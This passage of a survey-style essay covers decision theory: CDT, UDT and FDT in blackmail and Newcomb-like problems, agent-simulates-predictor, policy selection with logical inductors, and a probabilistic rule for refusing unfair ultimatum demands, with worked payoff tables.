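Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail shows why it isn't enough for an agent to start with CDT and then repair itself. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code. The agent can then rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, but she knows this and allows for it in her prediction.

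If the original code is of a kind that would rewrite itself to refuse, she will work this out and leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent would decide against the rewrite, because it can no longer affect what she deduces from the old code. If she has deduced that it would rewrite itself, there will be no virus and the rewrite gains nothing. If she has deduced that it wouldn't, the virus is coming, and an agent that has made itself refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent certain that the virus was coming would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

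Soares and Fallenstein conclude that any agent following CDT that can rewrite itself will prepare for every prediction people later make from its new code. It will remain exposed to anyone who copied its code before the rewrite.

Choosing between policies doesn't solve this by itself, because a policy the agent adopts today has no effect on yesterday's copy. The agent must also treat the researcher's deduction and its own choice as one procedure reaching one conclusion. The cases therefore separate the two ideas in UDT:

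| Agent | Evidential | Counterfactual | Retro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| CDT choosing between policies | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| UDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

### Blackmailers who make mistakes

A perfect predictor never threatens someone who would refuse, so refusing costs nothing, but real blackmailers make mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the virus case, the blackmailer demands $1,000 to suppress information that would cost each side $1,000,000. Someone who pays loses $1,000 every time, while someone who refuses is threatened only when the blackmailer misjudges her. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and is the better policy. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, and FDT recommends paying.

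In general, refusing is the better policy when the chance that a refuser faces a threat is less than the demand divided by the damage. That threshold is 0.1% with these sums. With the $100 million demand and the $150 million loss, it is two thirds, so refusing makes sense even against a poor predictor.

The extreme case is a blackmailer who doesn't predict at all. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss this case, but we can use their figures to work out when she would profit. Suppose she releases a virus against every trader without examining anyone's code. She gains $100 million from each trader who pays and loses $150 million on each who refuses. If s is the share who pay, her average gain per trader in millions of dollars is 100s − 150(1 − s), or 250s − 150, so she profits when more than 60% of traders pay.

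| Share who pay | Her average gain per threat |
|---|---|
| 50% | −$25m |
| 60% | $0 |
| 80% | $50m |
| 100% | $100m |

When 80% of traders pay, making threats is still worthwhile for her. Each trader who refuses loses $50 million more than one who pays, and deters nobody. She threatens every trader, so a refuser's chance of facing a threat is 1. That is above two thirds, so under UDT a lone trader should pay.

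The answer changes if many traders reason alike. Suppose half of them follow UDT and the rest always pay. If the UDT traders refuse, only 50% pay, and she loses money. If she tracks the overall share who pay, she will stop, so they should refuse. If she ignores even that, she is a fixed player like the rock, and refusing only adds to their losses.

### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that refusing to pay can be irrational even when it is the best policy. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so you have no reputation to protect. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. A person who refuses would probably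 not have received the threat, but you already have, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

In the discussion below Schwarz's essay, a defender of FDT correctly objected that FDT doesn't always recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing a demand for $1 is the better policy only if fewer than one refuser in a million faces a threat. Schwarz replied that he needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is that reliable and still makes a mistake. His example is therefore much more unusual than it looks, but the objection doesn't refute it.

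The two sides also measure success differently. Among people already facing a threat, those who pay do better, and among people who can see a million in the box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. FDT does better once we count how often each kind of person faces a threat or a full box. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results in each decision problem, however people came to face it. Parfit and Gauthier would have disagreed in the same way over Joe's refusal after Tom's glitch.

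Schwarz also doubts that deterring blackmail requires a new decision theory, since a change in what people want would be enough. Someone proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer along with himself will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who can see this will leave him alone. In the virus case, the satisfaction of ruining the blackmailer would have to be worth more than $50 million to him. The defender of FDT replied that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. The difference also matters in practice, because when a blackmailer threatens everyone, the proud man refuses and brings on the crash, while a lone follower of UDT pays.

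Schwarz's other example concerns a man deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have the child, which leaves him much worse off than a follower of CDT. The defender of FDT objected that the two choices can't be the same, because the father's existence didn't depend on his own choice in the way the son's seems to. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe the choices were the same.

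This dispute is hard to settle because FDT doesn't yet specify when two decisions count as outputs of the same procedure. It also requires agents to consider what would happen if a procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, which means supposing something mathematically false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Attempts to fill it with formal proofs ran into other difficulties.

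### Might the agent be the prediction?

Another reply to Schwarz questions whether the target of the threat knows that it is real. The blackmailer has to consider how the target would respond, so the person who seems to be reading the demand might exist only in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Soares and Fallenstein make the weaker claim that an updateless agent acts *as if* it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of the prediction.

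If the researcher predicts by running a detailed simulation, however, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the simulation, and then CDT can recommend refusing too. Let c be the agent's confidence that it is the simulation, and suppose it cares about the real agent's money. Refusing causes the researcher to keep the virus to herself if the agent is the simulation, and costs $150 million if the agent is real. Refusing therefore costs $150(1 − c) million on average. Paying costs $100 million in either case, assuming the other instance pays too, so refusing is better when c is more than 1/3.

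An agent that expects to pay also expects both the simulation and the real agent to see the virus, so it might reasonably set c at 1/2. Refusing then costs $75 million on average, so the agent should change its mind and refuse. The same reasoning can protect it from Retro Blackmail if it might be the instance that the researcher is running from the old code.

This defence needs no change to CDT, but it depends on how the blackmailer makes predictions. It fails against a blackmailer who reads the agent's code and reasons about it in general terms, or who has noticed that agents of this type always pay. It also fails if the simulated agent cares only about what happens to itself.

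### A demon who rewards two-boxers

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have examined. Schwarz challenges this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she expects that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but doing so yields only $1,000 for people who would take one box in the original, compared with $1,001,000 for those who would take both.

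The demon responds to what an agent would do, whichever theory the agent follows. If that is enough to make a problem fair, Newcomb's Revenge is a fair problem in which FDT does worse than CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower definition, on which the outcome may depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge doesn't meet it, because the money depends on behaviour in another problem. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists won't accept that Newcomb's problem meets this definition either, because the result depends partly on what is already in the opaque box.

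A reader of Schwarz's essay argued that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, while hardly anyone acts like the demon. There is good reason to expect this with threats, because a blackmailer saves herself trouble by avoiding people who would refuse, whereas the demon gets nothing in return for her million. The case for a policy of refusal therefore depends on what predictors want, which no definition of fairness can establish.

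### Do agents come to hold such policies?

Even if refusing is the best policy, agents may not arrive at it. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) wrote a simulation in which FDT competes directly with other decision theories, and argues that FDT also performs well in classical games without a special predictor. Such a simulation can test whether FDT would spread in the programmer's chosen environment once some agents had it, but not how an agent would acquire it. Evolution could also have made people refuse threats by changing what they want, as in Schwarz's example of the proud man.

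In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what a value-based learner, a common type of learning program, learns from experience. Such a learner estimates the reward for each act in each situation, corrects the estimate after every attempt, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if the learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it selects is the best one available, given that the learner is following that policy.

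In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only x, the probability that the learner takes one box. She fills the opaque box with probability x. A full box is worth 10, and taking both boxes always adds 5.

| x | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever its current policy, the learner gets 5 more reward from taking both boxes than from taking one. It therefore takes both more often, so the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's average reward drops from 10 towards 5. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, but it also gives the lowest average reward.

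Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The careful days have fewer accidents, so the car learns to drive carefully. But once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the benefit of a careful day but not the harm of a reputation for caution. They cite reports of people bullying timid automated cars in this way.

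The theorem suggests that a policy of refusal is fragile in the virus case. The theorem covers only situations that the learner keeps meeting, so a program that refuses and never sees a threat has no reason to change its policy. But if it keeps receiving threats by mistake and sometimes tries paying, it will learn that paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. It will then pay more and more often, and a blackmailer who monitors its policy will begin to threaten it on purpose.

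The result depends on what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies and usually settle on the best policy they consider. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small program that also evaluates policies. It keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and chooses the policy whose worst result across the set is best. When an observation rules out some course of events, the program still counts the value it would have had there, so that its evaluations after the observation agree with those it made before.

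Aryal and colleagues report that their program chooses the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better than agents using classical decision theories. They describe it as a proof of concept for problems with a single repeated decision and a finite number of outcomes. The program also relies on a model of the type of environment it is in, so its success does not show whether a learner could discover for itself that someone was predicting it.

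## When the better predictor earns less, 2011 to 2017

In the blackmail cases, the predictor understood the agent at least as well as the agent understood her. Gary Drescher thought of a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and loses a million dollars because of it. Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011 as "agent simulates predictor". In a closely related demand game, an ordinary person gets $9 from a machine that can predict everything he does. Both problems are awkward for UDT in particular, because it had seemed to deal with predictors better than its rivals.

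### A prediction that the agent can work out

The boxes hold the same sums as in Newcomb's problem. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but she knows which decision theory it follows, and she knows that it can simulate her completely. She bases her forecast on this general knowledge. The agent reasons as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and learns what she has forecast.
2. It treats the forecast as settled, because the simulation gives the same result whatever the agent is thinking of doing.
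3. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
4. It therefore takes both boxes, whichever forecast it found.

The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. She sees that the agent will take both boxes whatever she forecasts, so she leaves the opaque box empty. Her forecast is correct, and so is the agent's simulation of her, but the agent gets only $1,000.

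The agent would have done better not to run the simulation. The predictor could have followed a short chain of reasoning that ended in taking one box, and she would have filled that box.

| What the agent does | What the predictor expects | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates her and picks the best reply | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Doesn't simulate her, takes both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
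| Doesn't simulate her, takes one box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates her, takes one box whatever it finds | One box | $1,000,000 |

The last row shows that the information does no harm by itself. The agent loses the million because it will act on what it finds, and the predictor knows this. Like the player who leaves a letter unopened, the agent needs to stay ignorant only if it can't keep to a policy once it knows the answer.

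UDT was supposed to let an agent keep to a policy, and it does when both boxes are transparent. This doesn't extend to an agent that can simulate the predictor. That agent also knows what is in the boxes, but it has calculated the contents instead of observing them. A policy assigns acts to observations, and when choosing one, UDT in its usual form sets aside only what the agent observes, not what it can calculate.

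### Choosing a policy by proof

Whether UDT really fails here depends on exactly how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein describe a precise version called proof-based UDT. It starts with a program that computes the outcome of the situation, a description of the agent's own program, a list of policies and a list of possible outcomes. It then does the following:

1. Take the best outcome on the list.
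2. For each policy in turn, look for a proof that if the agent adopts this policy, this outcome follows.
3. Adopt the first policy for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is none, move to the next-best outcome and go back to step 2.
5. If the outcomes run out, adopt the first policy on the list.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. The agent doesn't need to find copies of itself in the world, because any copy that matters will appear in the proofs.

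In Retro Blackmail, for example, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm first searches for a proof that paying leads to 0 and finds none, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's deduction follows the same program and reaches the same answer. It therefore refuses without considering the worse outcomes.

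No real computer could run this algorithm, because it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy, but point out that the definition works poorly when outcomes are random or when PA is too weak to supply the proofs.

False suppositions are another difficulty. Suppose the algorithm is assessing another program that always answers "Low", although it could earn more by answering "High". There is a proof that this program never answers "Medium". Since anything follows from a falsehood, there is also a proof that answering "Medium" would give the best possible outcome, so the algorithm may recommend "Medium".

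The algorithm avoids this mistake when it assesses itself. If it found a proof that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best outcome, and would adopt it. That would contradict the proof, so if PA is consistent, no such proof exists. Proof-based UDT therefore can't prove in advance what it will do, but it may still be able to prove what a predictor will do.

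### Two versions with opposite results

One player can be stronger than another because it can search through more proofs or because it starts from stronger axioms. The ZFC axioms of set theory, for example, are stronger than PA, and they are enough to prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true.

In both formal versions below, the agent looks for a proof that some choice leads to $1,001,000, then that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the first choice for which it finds a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if she proves that the agent will take one box.

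In the version where the *agent trusts the predictor*, the agent uses ZFC but can check only proofs up to a certain length. The predictor uses PA and can search for as long as she likes. The agent can't run her search to the end, but it can reason about the result:

- If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because ZFC shows that PA is right about such things.
- If the agent takes one box, PA can prove it, because the agent's calculation is finite and PA can check it line by line.

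The box is therefore full exactly when the agent takes one box. If the limit on proof length is high enough, the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that any choice leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

In the version where the agent simulates the predictor, the two swap methods. The predictor now uses ZFC and checks only proofs up to the limit, while the agent uses PA and can search indefinitely. The agent can therefore run her whole search and prove what she forecast. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that taking both leads to $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it also takes both. The predictor can quickly prove in ZFC that the agent will take both in either case, so she leaves the box empty.

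| Version | Agent | Predictor | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Strong axioms, limited search | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Weaker axioms, unlimited search | Strong axioms, limited search | $1,000 |

The agent that trusts the predictor can prove that her forecast will match its choice, even though it doesn't know what she forecast. The agent that simulates her learns the forecast but can't prove that it is correct, because PA can't show that ZFC is reliable. As far as this agent can tell, the forecast has nothing to do with its choice. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains the same two results with halting oracles, so the difference doesn't come from these particular limits on search.

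In the formal version, the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, so one could fairly argue that it is right to take both boxes. That argument doesn't apply to Drescher's story, where the agent may be quite sure that the predictor is good. Once the agent has calculated her forecast, it assigns that forecast a probability of 1 whichever choice it considers, so her reliability no longer affects its decision.

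### The person who writes down 9

Soares and Fallenstein describe a $10 demand game with the same structure, in which a person and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. The machine follows UDT and can simulate the person completely. The person knows only vaguely how UDT works, but has heard that it is extremely good at prediction. He expects the machine to predict a 9 and write 1, so he writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1.

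Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable, and suggest that the person almost has an "epistemic high ground" because he can't predict UDT in detail. They credit the game to Slepnev, but a commenter in a later discussion believed he had invented it himself and couldn't find it in the work they cite. The commenter also thought Drescher had devised the problem with the boxes as a simplified version of this game.

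UDT isn't alone in giving way. If the machine already knows that the other number is 9, all three theories give the same answer:

| Theory | How it treats the 9 | Writes | Gets | What might lead it to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Holds it fixed, as something its choice can't affect | 1 | $1 | Binding itself where the person can see, before he writes |
| EDT | Is certain of it whichever number it considers | 1 | $1 | Choosing before it learns the number |
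| Proof-based UDT | Proves it, then finds nothing better than $1 that it can also prove | 1 | $1 | Choosing before it proves the number |

All three concede because they assume the 9 would still be there if they chose differently. This is true of a rock with a 9 on it, but not of the person, who wrote 9 only because he expected the machine to write 1. He is exploiting the machine in the sense defined earlier.

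UDT, described informally, seems to avoid this. If the machine's policy were to write 5 whatever happened, a person who understood that would not write 9, so always writing 5 is the better policy. Proof-based UDT doesn't reach that conclusion, even though it refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher deduces what the agent's program will do, so the agent can't work out the result of that deduction without settling its own answer. The person writing 9 relies on a rule of thumb about strong predictors, which is so simple that the machine can calculate his number without first settling its own. The machine then treats his number as a given, so his cruder picture of the machine gets him more money.

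### How accurate the machine has to be

Demanding more can still be the better choice when the machine sometimes predicts wrongly. In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), a commenter analysed a smaller game with $3 to share, in which the machine correctly predicts the person's number with probability p and writes down what would be left. Demanding $2 earns the person $2p on average, while demanding $1 earns $1 for certain, so he should demand $2 whenever p is more than 1/2.

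The same method works for the $10 game. Suppose the person will write either 5 or 9, and the machine forecasts which with accuracy p. The machine writes 5 if it forecasts 5, and 1 if it forecasts 9. Writing 5 always earns the person $5, because the machine never writes more than 5. Writing 9 earns $9p on average, so a person who knows p will write 9 if p is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

| Machine's accuracy | Person writes | Person's average | Machine's average |
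|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 55% | 5 | $5.00 | $3.20 |
| 60% | 9 | $5.40 | $0.60 |
| 80% | 9 | $7.20 | $0.80 |
| 100% | 9 | $9.00 | $1.00 |

On these assumptions, the machine earns more than three times as much when it is right 55% of the time as when it is always right. But the person's opinion of its accuracy, rather than its actual accuracy, lowers its earnings. If the person mistook a perfect predictor for a poor one, the predictor would face a 5 and get $5.

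Several people in the 2015 discussion thought the game was just another example of commitment. One compared it to playing Chicken against God, who knows that you won't swerve and so has to swerve himself. Another objected that the person hasn't made a commitment, since writing a number is a move in the game. That is true, but a player who has foreseen the move can't influence it by threatening or pleading, so the move has the same effect as a commitment.

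Someone else pointed out that the person is also a perfect predictor, because he correctly foresees that the machine will write 1. But he couldn't foresee opponents' moves in general. He only needs to know that the machine predicts well and always picks the best reply, and he needs less skill when those two facts are better known.

### Is the problem a fair one?

Drescher's problem is consistent, although some readers thought it contradicted itself. We work out what the predictor does by supposing that she responds to the agent's choice, and what the agent does by supposing that her forecast stays the same whatever the agent chooses. These suppositions don't conflict, because the second is only part of the agent's reasoning. In the story, the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent takes both boxes.

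Others objected that the predictor is effectively a rock. The problem stipulates that she forecasts two-boxing, so the agent can't get the million, and it could just as easily have stipulated that she forecasts one-boxing. But the problem doesn't need to stipulate her forecast, because she reaches it by considering what kind of agent she faces. She would reach a different forecast about an agent that ignored the results of its simulation. The same is true of the person who writes 9.

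The criticism that the problem is unfair is harder to answer. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* (2019), Chris Leong doubted that Drescher's problem meets Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem, in which only the agent's behaviour in the problem may affect the outcome. His reason was that the predictor can forecast an agent reliably only if its reasoning is simple enough for her to follow. Two agents that both take one box might get different amounts if one reached its decision by a calculation too long for her to follow. A commenter who had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT agreed that Drescher's problem didn't fit any of them.

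Another commenter replied with a repeated version, a long series of these problems in which the predictor can see everything that happened in the earlier ones. If an agent consistently takes one box, the predictor will eventually learn to expect it, however complicated the agent's reasoning is. Only the agent's policy then matters, so the problem is fair. This answers Leong's point about complexity, but a series of problems can also give the agent an ordinary reason to build a good reputation. To keep the original difficulty, we have to assume that the agent cares only about the boxes now in front of it.

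The commenter who claimed to have invented the demand game saw no reason to exclude it even if it was unfair. He argued that it resembles real bargaining and that it might be possible to solve it without doing worse elsewhere. If one theory does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, an agent could identify which kind it faces and use the theory that suits it. The suggestion is reasonable, but an agent that has studied its problem closely enough to identify it may already have worked out the forecast.

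### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Abram Demski tried to deal with this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His proposal uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it spends more time calculating. It works like a betting market, in which the prices of statements serve as their probabilities. If n stands for the total time available, and f(n) for some much shorter time, the agent does the following:

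1. It runs the inductor for the short time f(n), which gives it a rough set of probabilities.
2. It uses these to estimate how well it would do under various policies. Each policy is a program that turns later, better-informed probabilities into an act.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor for the full time n, gives the results to the policy and does what the policy says.

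The agent keeps nearly all of its thinking time but decides how to use the results before it knows them. This lets it be updateless about what it will calculate as well as what it will see.

In Drescher's problem, f(n) must be short enough that the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and the agent doesn't yet know her forecast. The agent then expects a policy of taking one box to go with a full box, so it selects that policy. Later it has time to work out exactly what she forecast, but the policy it is following takes one box anyway.

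The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If she puts in money in proportion to her confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent should always take one. Demski notes that if she puts in the full million whenever her confidence is at least 95%, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. With the usual $1,000 in the other box, taking both boxes 5% of the time would earn an extra $50 on average.

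Demski found that an agent using his method also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, and that the method handles counterfactual mugging. Suppose someone looks up a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000, provided it would have paid had the digit been even. Before working out the digit, an agent that thinks odd and even equally likely expects to gain (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 from being willing to pay. An agent that selects its policy at this point will still pay after working out that the digit is even.

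### How long to think first

This works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right time. If f(n) is too long, the agent will already have worked out the predictor's forecast or the digit of pi, and it will take both boxes or refuse to pay. If f(n) is too short, the agent's probabilities are hardly better than guesses. An agent that hadn't yet worked out 7 × 8 might give up money for a reward it would receive only if the answer were 54.

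Demski admits that his method gives no guidance on where to stop, and calls it a "dirty trick". His results cover only what the agent does in the long run, as n grows, and the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies when f(n) is shorter.

What the agent knows at the start also matters. Demski imagines a programmer who wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs its code only if she foresees that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses a policy before working out whether it exists, it will choose to plant. But if its starting assumptions imply that it exists, no choice of f(n) is early enough for it to choose planting.

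In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment. Demski sketched a proof that an agent using his method, however short it makes f(n), eventually finds an argument that crossing is a bad idea and so stops crossing altogether. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

Readers suggested ways to choose the stopping point less arbitrarily. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the agent's beliefs at that stage would be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo proposed adding an earlier stage, f(f(n)), in which the agent would decide how to use the thinking it does by f(n). Martín Soto answered that more stages might help in particular cases but leave more of the decision to an even less informed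 version of the agent. An agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

Soto's point applies to the demand game. Suppose the machine expects to face a 9 whenever it is willing to write 1. Let w be the probability that the 9 comes from someone who would write 5 if he expected the machine to insist on 5. Otherwise, it comes from a rock. Always writing 5 earns $5w on average, and always giving the best reply earns $1, so the machine should insist on 5 if w is more than 1/5. But it has to estimate w before it has studied the opponent, and a little more thought might move its estimate from 10% to 30%, which would reverse its policy. Later proposals tried to soften the choice by having the agent refuse only some of the time, at random.

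The opponent may also be choosing when to stop thinking. Demski expected the results to change dramatically if two agents used different versions of f. If the opponent settles on 9 after very little thought, and the machine thinks long enough to discover this before selecting a policy, the 9 is again a known fact. The machine's best policy is then to write 1. Each side therefore has a reason to settle its policy before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo stated this problem in general terms in 2019.

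## Refusing unfair demands with a set probability, 2016 to 2024

The machine in the demand game gets nothing from a rock if it always insists on $5, but always giving the best reply encourages people to demand $9. It could instead give way at random, often enough to get some of the money but too rarely to make demanding $9 worthwhile.

### How the idea developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky first looked for a compromise of this kind in 2013. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he considered two programs that can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each program totals 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

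Suppose one program will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if a second program cooperates in all four. The second program would get 9 by agreeing and 8 by refusing, but the first would get 14 if it agreed. Yudkowsky thought a rational program should refuse, because otherwise everyone who read its code would propose the same terms.

Refusing is wasteful if the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If one side thinks 12 each is fair, the other thinks it should get 13 and its partner 11, and both insist, they get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggested that the first side could accept a bargain that gives the other side 11 and itself 10. The side that asked for more then gets less than it would have from an equal split, so nobody has a reason to exaggerate what they consider fair.

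In the standard ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $10, and a responder either accepts it or leaves them both with nothing. An accepted offer always shares out the whole sum, so it can't give both players less than a fair split would. But if the responder sometimes refuses at random, both can get less on average than they would from a fair split.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, set out a rule for refusing unfair demands with a set probability. A responder who follows CDT or EDT accepts $1, since the offer is already in front of her. An updateless responder can do much better against a proposer who follows CDT. If her policy is to refuse anything below $9, his best reply is to offer $9, so she exploits him. Two updateless players can't both do this. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had derived a solution from decision theory alone, and he offered his rule as an informal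 suggestion.

The method starts with the share the responder considers fair. Yudkowsky used $5, each player's Shapley value, which is the average amount a player adds to the total across every order in which the players could join. The first player to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each averages $5.

The responder accepts any offer of at least $5. She doesn't refuse everything below it, because then two people who put the fair share at $5 and $4.99 might get nothing. She also doesn't accept everything below it, because then proposers would offer her less. If F is the share she considers fair for the proposer, and k is the larger sum he would keep, she accepts with a probability slightly below:

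**F/k**

If he offers $4, he would keep $6, so she accepts just under 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. If he offers $1, he would keep $9, so she accepts just under 5/9 of the time, or about 56%.

There are many ways to choose "slightly below". Yudkowsky's 2016 formula raises F/k to the power 1.01, so the gap widens as the demand grows. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives acceptance rates of 83% for a $4 offer and 71% for a $3 offer, so the proposer averages $4.98 and $4.97 respectively.

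Yudkowsky later used the rule in his online novel *Planecrash*, where children learn it by dividing sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* reproduces the lesson with $10 instead of sweets. The children learn that refusing is not revenge, since a low offer may be an honest mistake. They refuse just often enough that nobody gains by pretending to have a different idea of what is fair.

### Why an unfair demand doesn't pay

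The proof is short. Suppose the proposer knows the responder's rule and gets nothing if she refuses.

1. If he keeps F or less, he can't get more than F.
2. If he keeps k, which is more than F, she accepts with some probability p below F/k. He averages p × k, which is less than F/k × k, or F.
3. If he chooses his demand at random, his average is a mixture of amounts that are all F or less, so it can't exceed F either.

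He therefore does best by asking for exactly F. The responder can't accept unfair demands much more often without losing this protection. If she accepted a demand of k with probability F/k, he would be indifferent between the fair demand and the unfair one, and if she accepted more often he would prefer the unfair one.

The proof covers a proposer who fixed his demand years ago as well as one who has just thought of it. But it needs a correction if he gets something other than zero when she refuses. Call that amount d. His average from the unfair demand is then pk + (1 − p)d, which is less than F only if:

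**p < (F − d)/(k − d)**

Yudkowsky had warned in 2013 that the penalty must take account of the other side's alternatives. Suppose a proposer whose fair share is $5 demands $9, but can get $3 elsewhere if the responder refuses. To keep his average below $5, she must accept with a probability of less than (5 − 3)/(9 − 3), or one third. If she accepted with the usual probability of 5/9, he would average $6.33.

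The table below compares four possible policies when there is no such alternative. Each cell gives the proposer's average first. The amounts in the last column are very slightly too high because she accepts with a probability slightly below F/k.

| Offer | Always accept | Refuse below $5 | Accept a fraction x with probability x | Accept just under F/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $2.50, $2.50 | $5, $5 |
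| $4 | $6, $4 | $0, $0 | $2.40, $1.60 | $5, $3.33 |
| $3 | $7, $3 | $0, $0 | $2.10, $0.90 | $5, $2.14 |
| $2 | $8, $2 | $0, $0 | $1.60, $0.40 | $5, $1.25 |
| $1 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0.90, $0.10 | $5, $0.56 |

Always accepting is the only policy that rewards low offers. Under each of the others, the proposer does best by offering $5, but the policies differ in how much money they waste when the proposer offers less. The policy in the fourth column wastes half the money on average even after a fair offer. Accepting every offer of at least $5 would fix this, but the responder would still refuse a $4 offer 60% of the time, when refusing it 17% of the time is enough to deter it.

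### Playing against a fixed $9

In the demand game, an agent that foresees a demand of $9 can follow the rule by demanding $1 just under 5/9 of the time and a larger amount otherwise. The player who always demands $9 then averages slightly less than $5. The agent averages about $0.56, compared with $1 if it always conceded and nothing if it always refused.

The agent still gets much less than its opponent. The rule only stops the opponent from doing better than he would have by asking for $5.

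The agent gives up $0.44 on average against a 9 that would have been written anyway, hoping to meet fewer 9s. As before, let w be the probability that a 9 comes from someone who would write 5 if a 9 didn't pay. Following the rule earns the agent 5w + (5/9)(1 − w) dollars on average, which is more than $1 if w is above 1/10. Insisting on 5 earns more than $1 only if w is above 1/5, and it earns less than random refusal unless w is 1.

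If someone designed a robot to accept nothing below $9, Yudkowsky would apply the rule and offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. He would not apply the rule to a field with a poor yield, though other writers have disputed whether natural fixed players should be treated differently from designed ones.

### How people respond to low offers

Yudkowsky compares his rule with the results of ultimatum experiments, in which the great majority of proposers offer at least $4. One set of acceptance rates looks like this:

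| Offer | People who accept | Proposer's average | Highest safe rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% |
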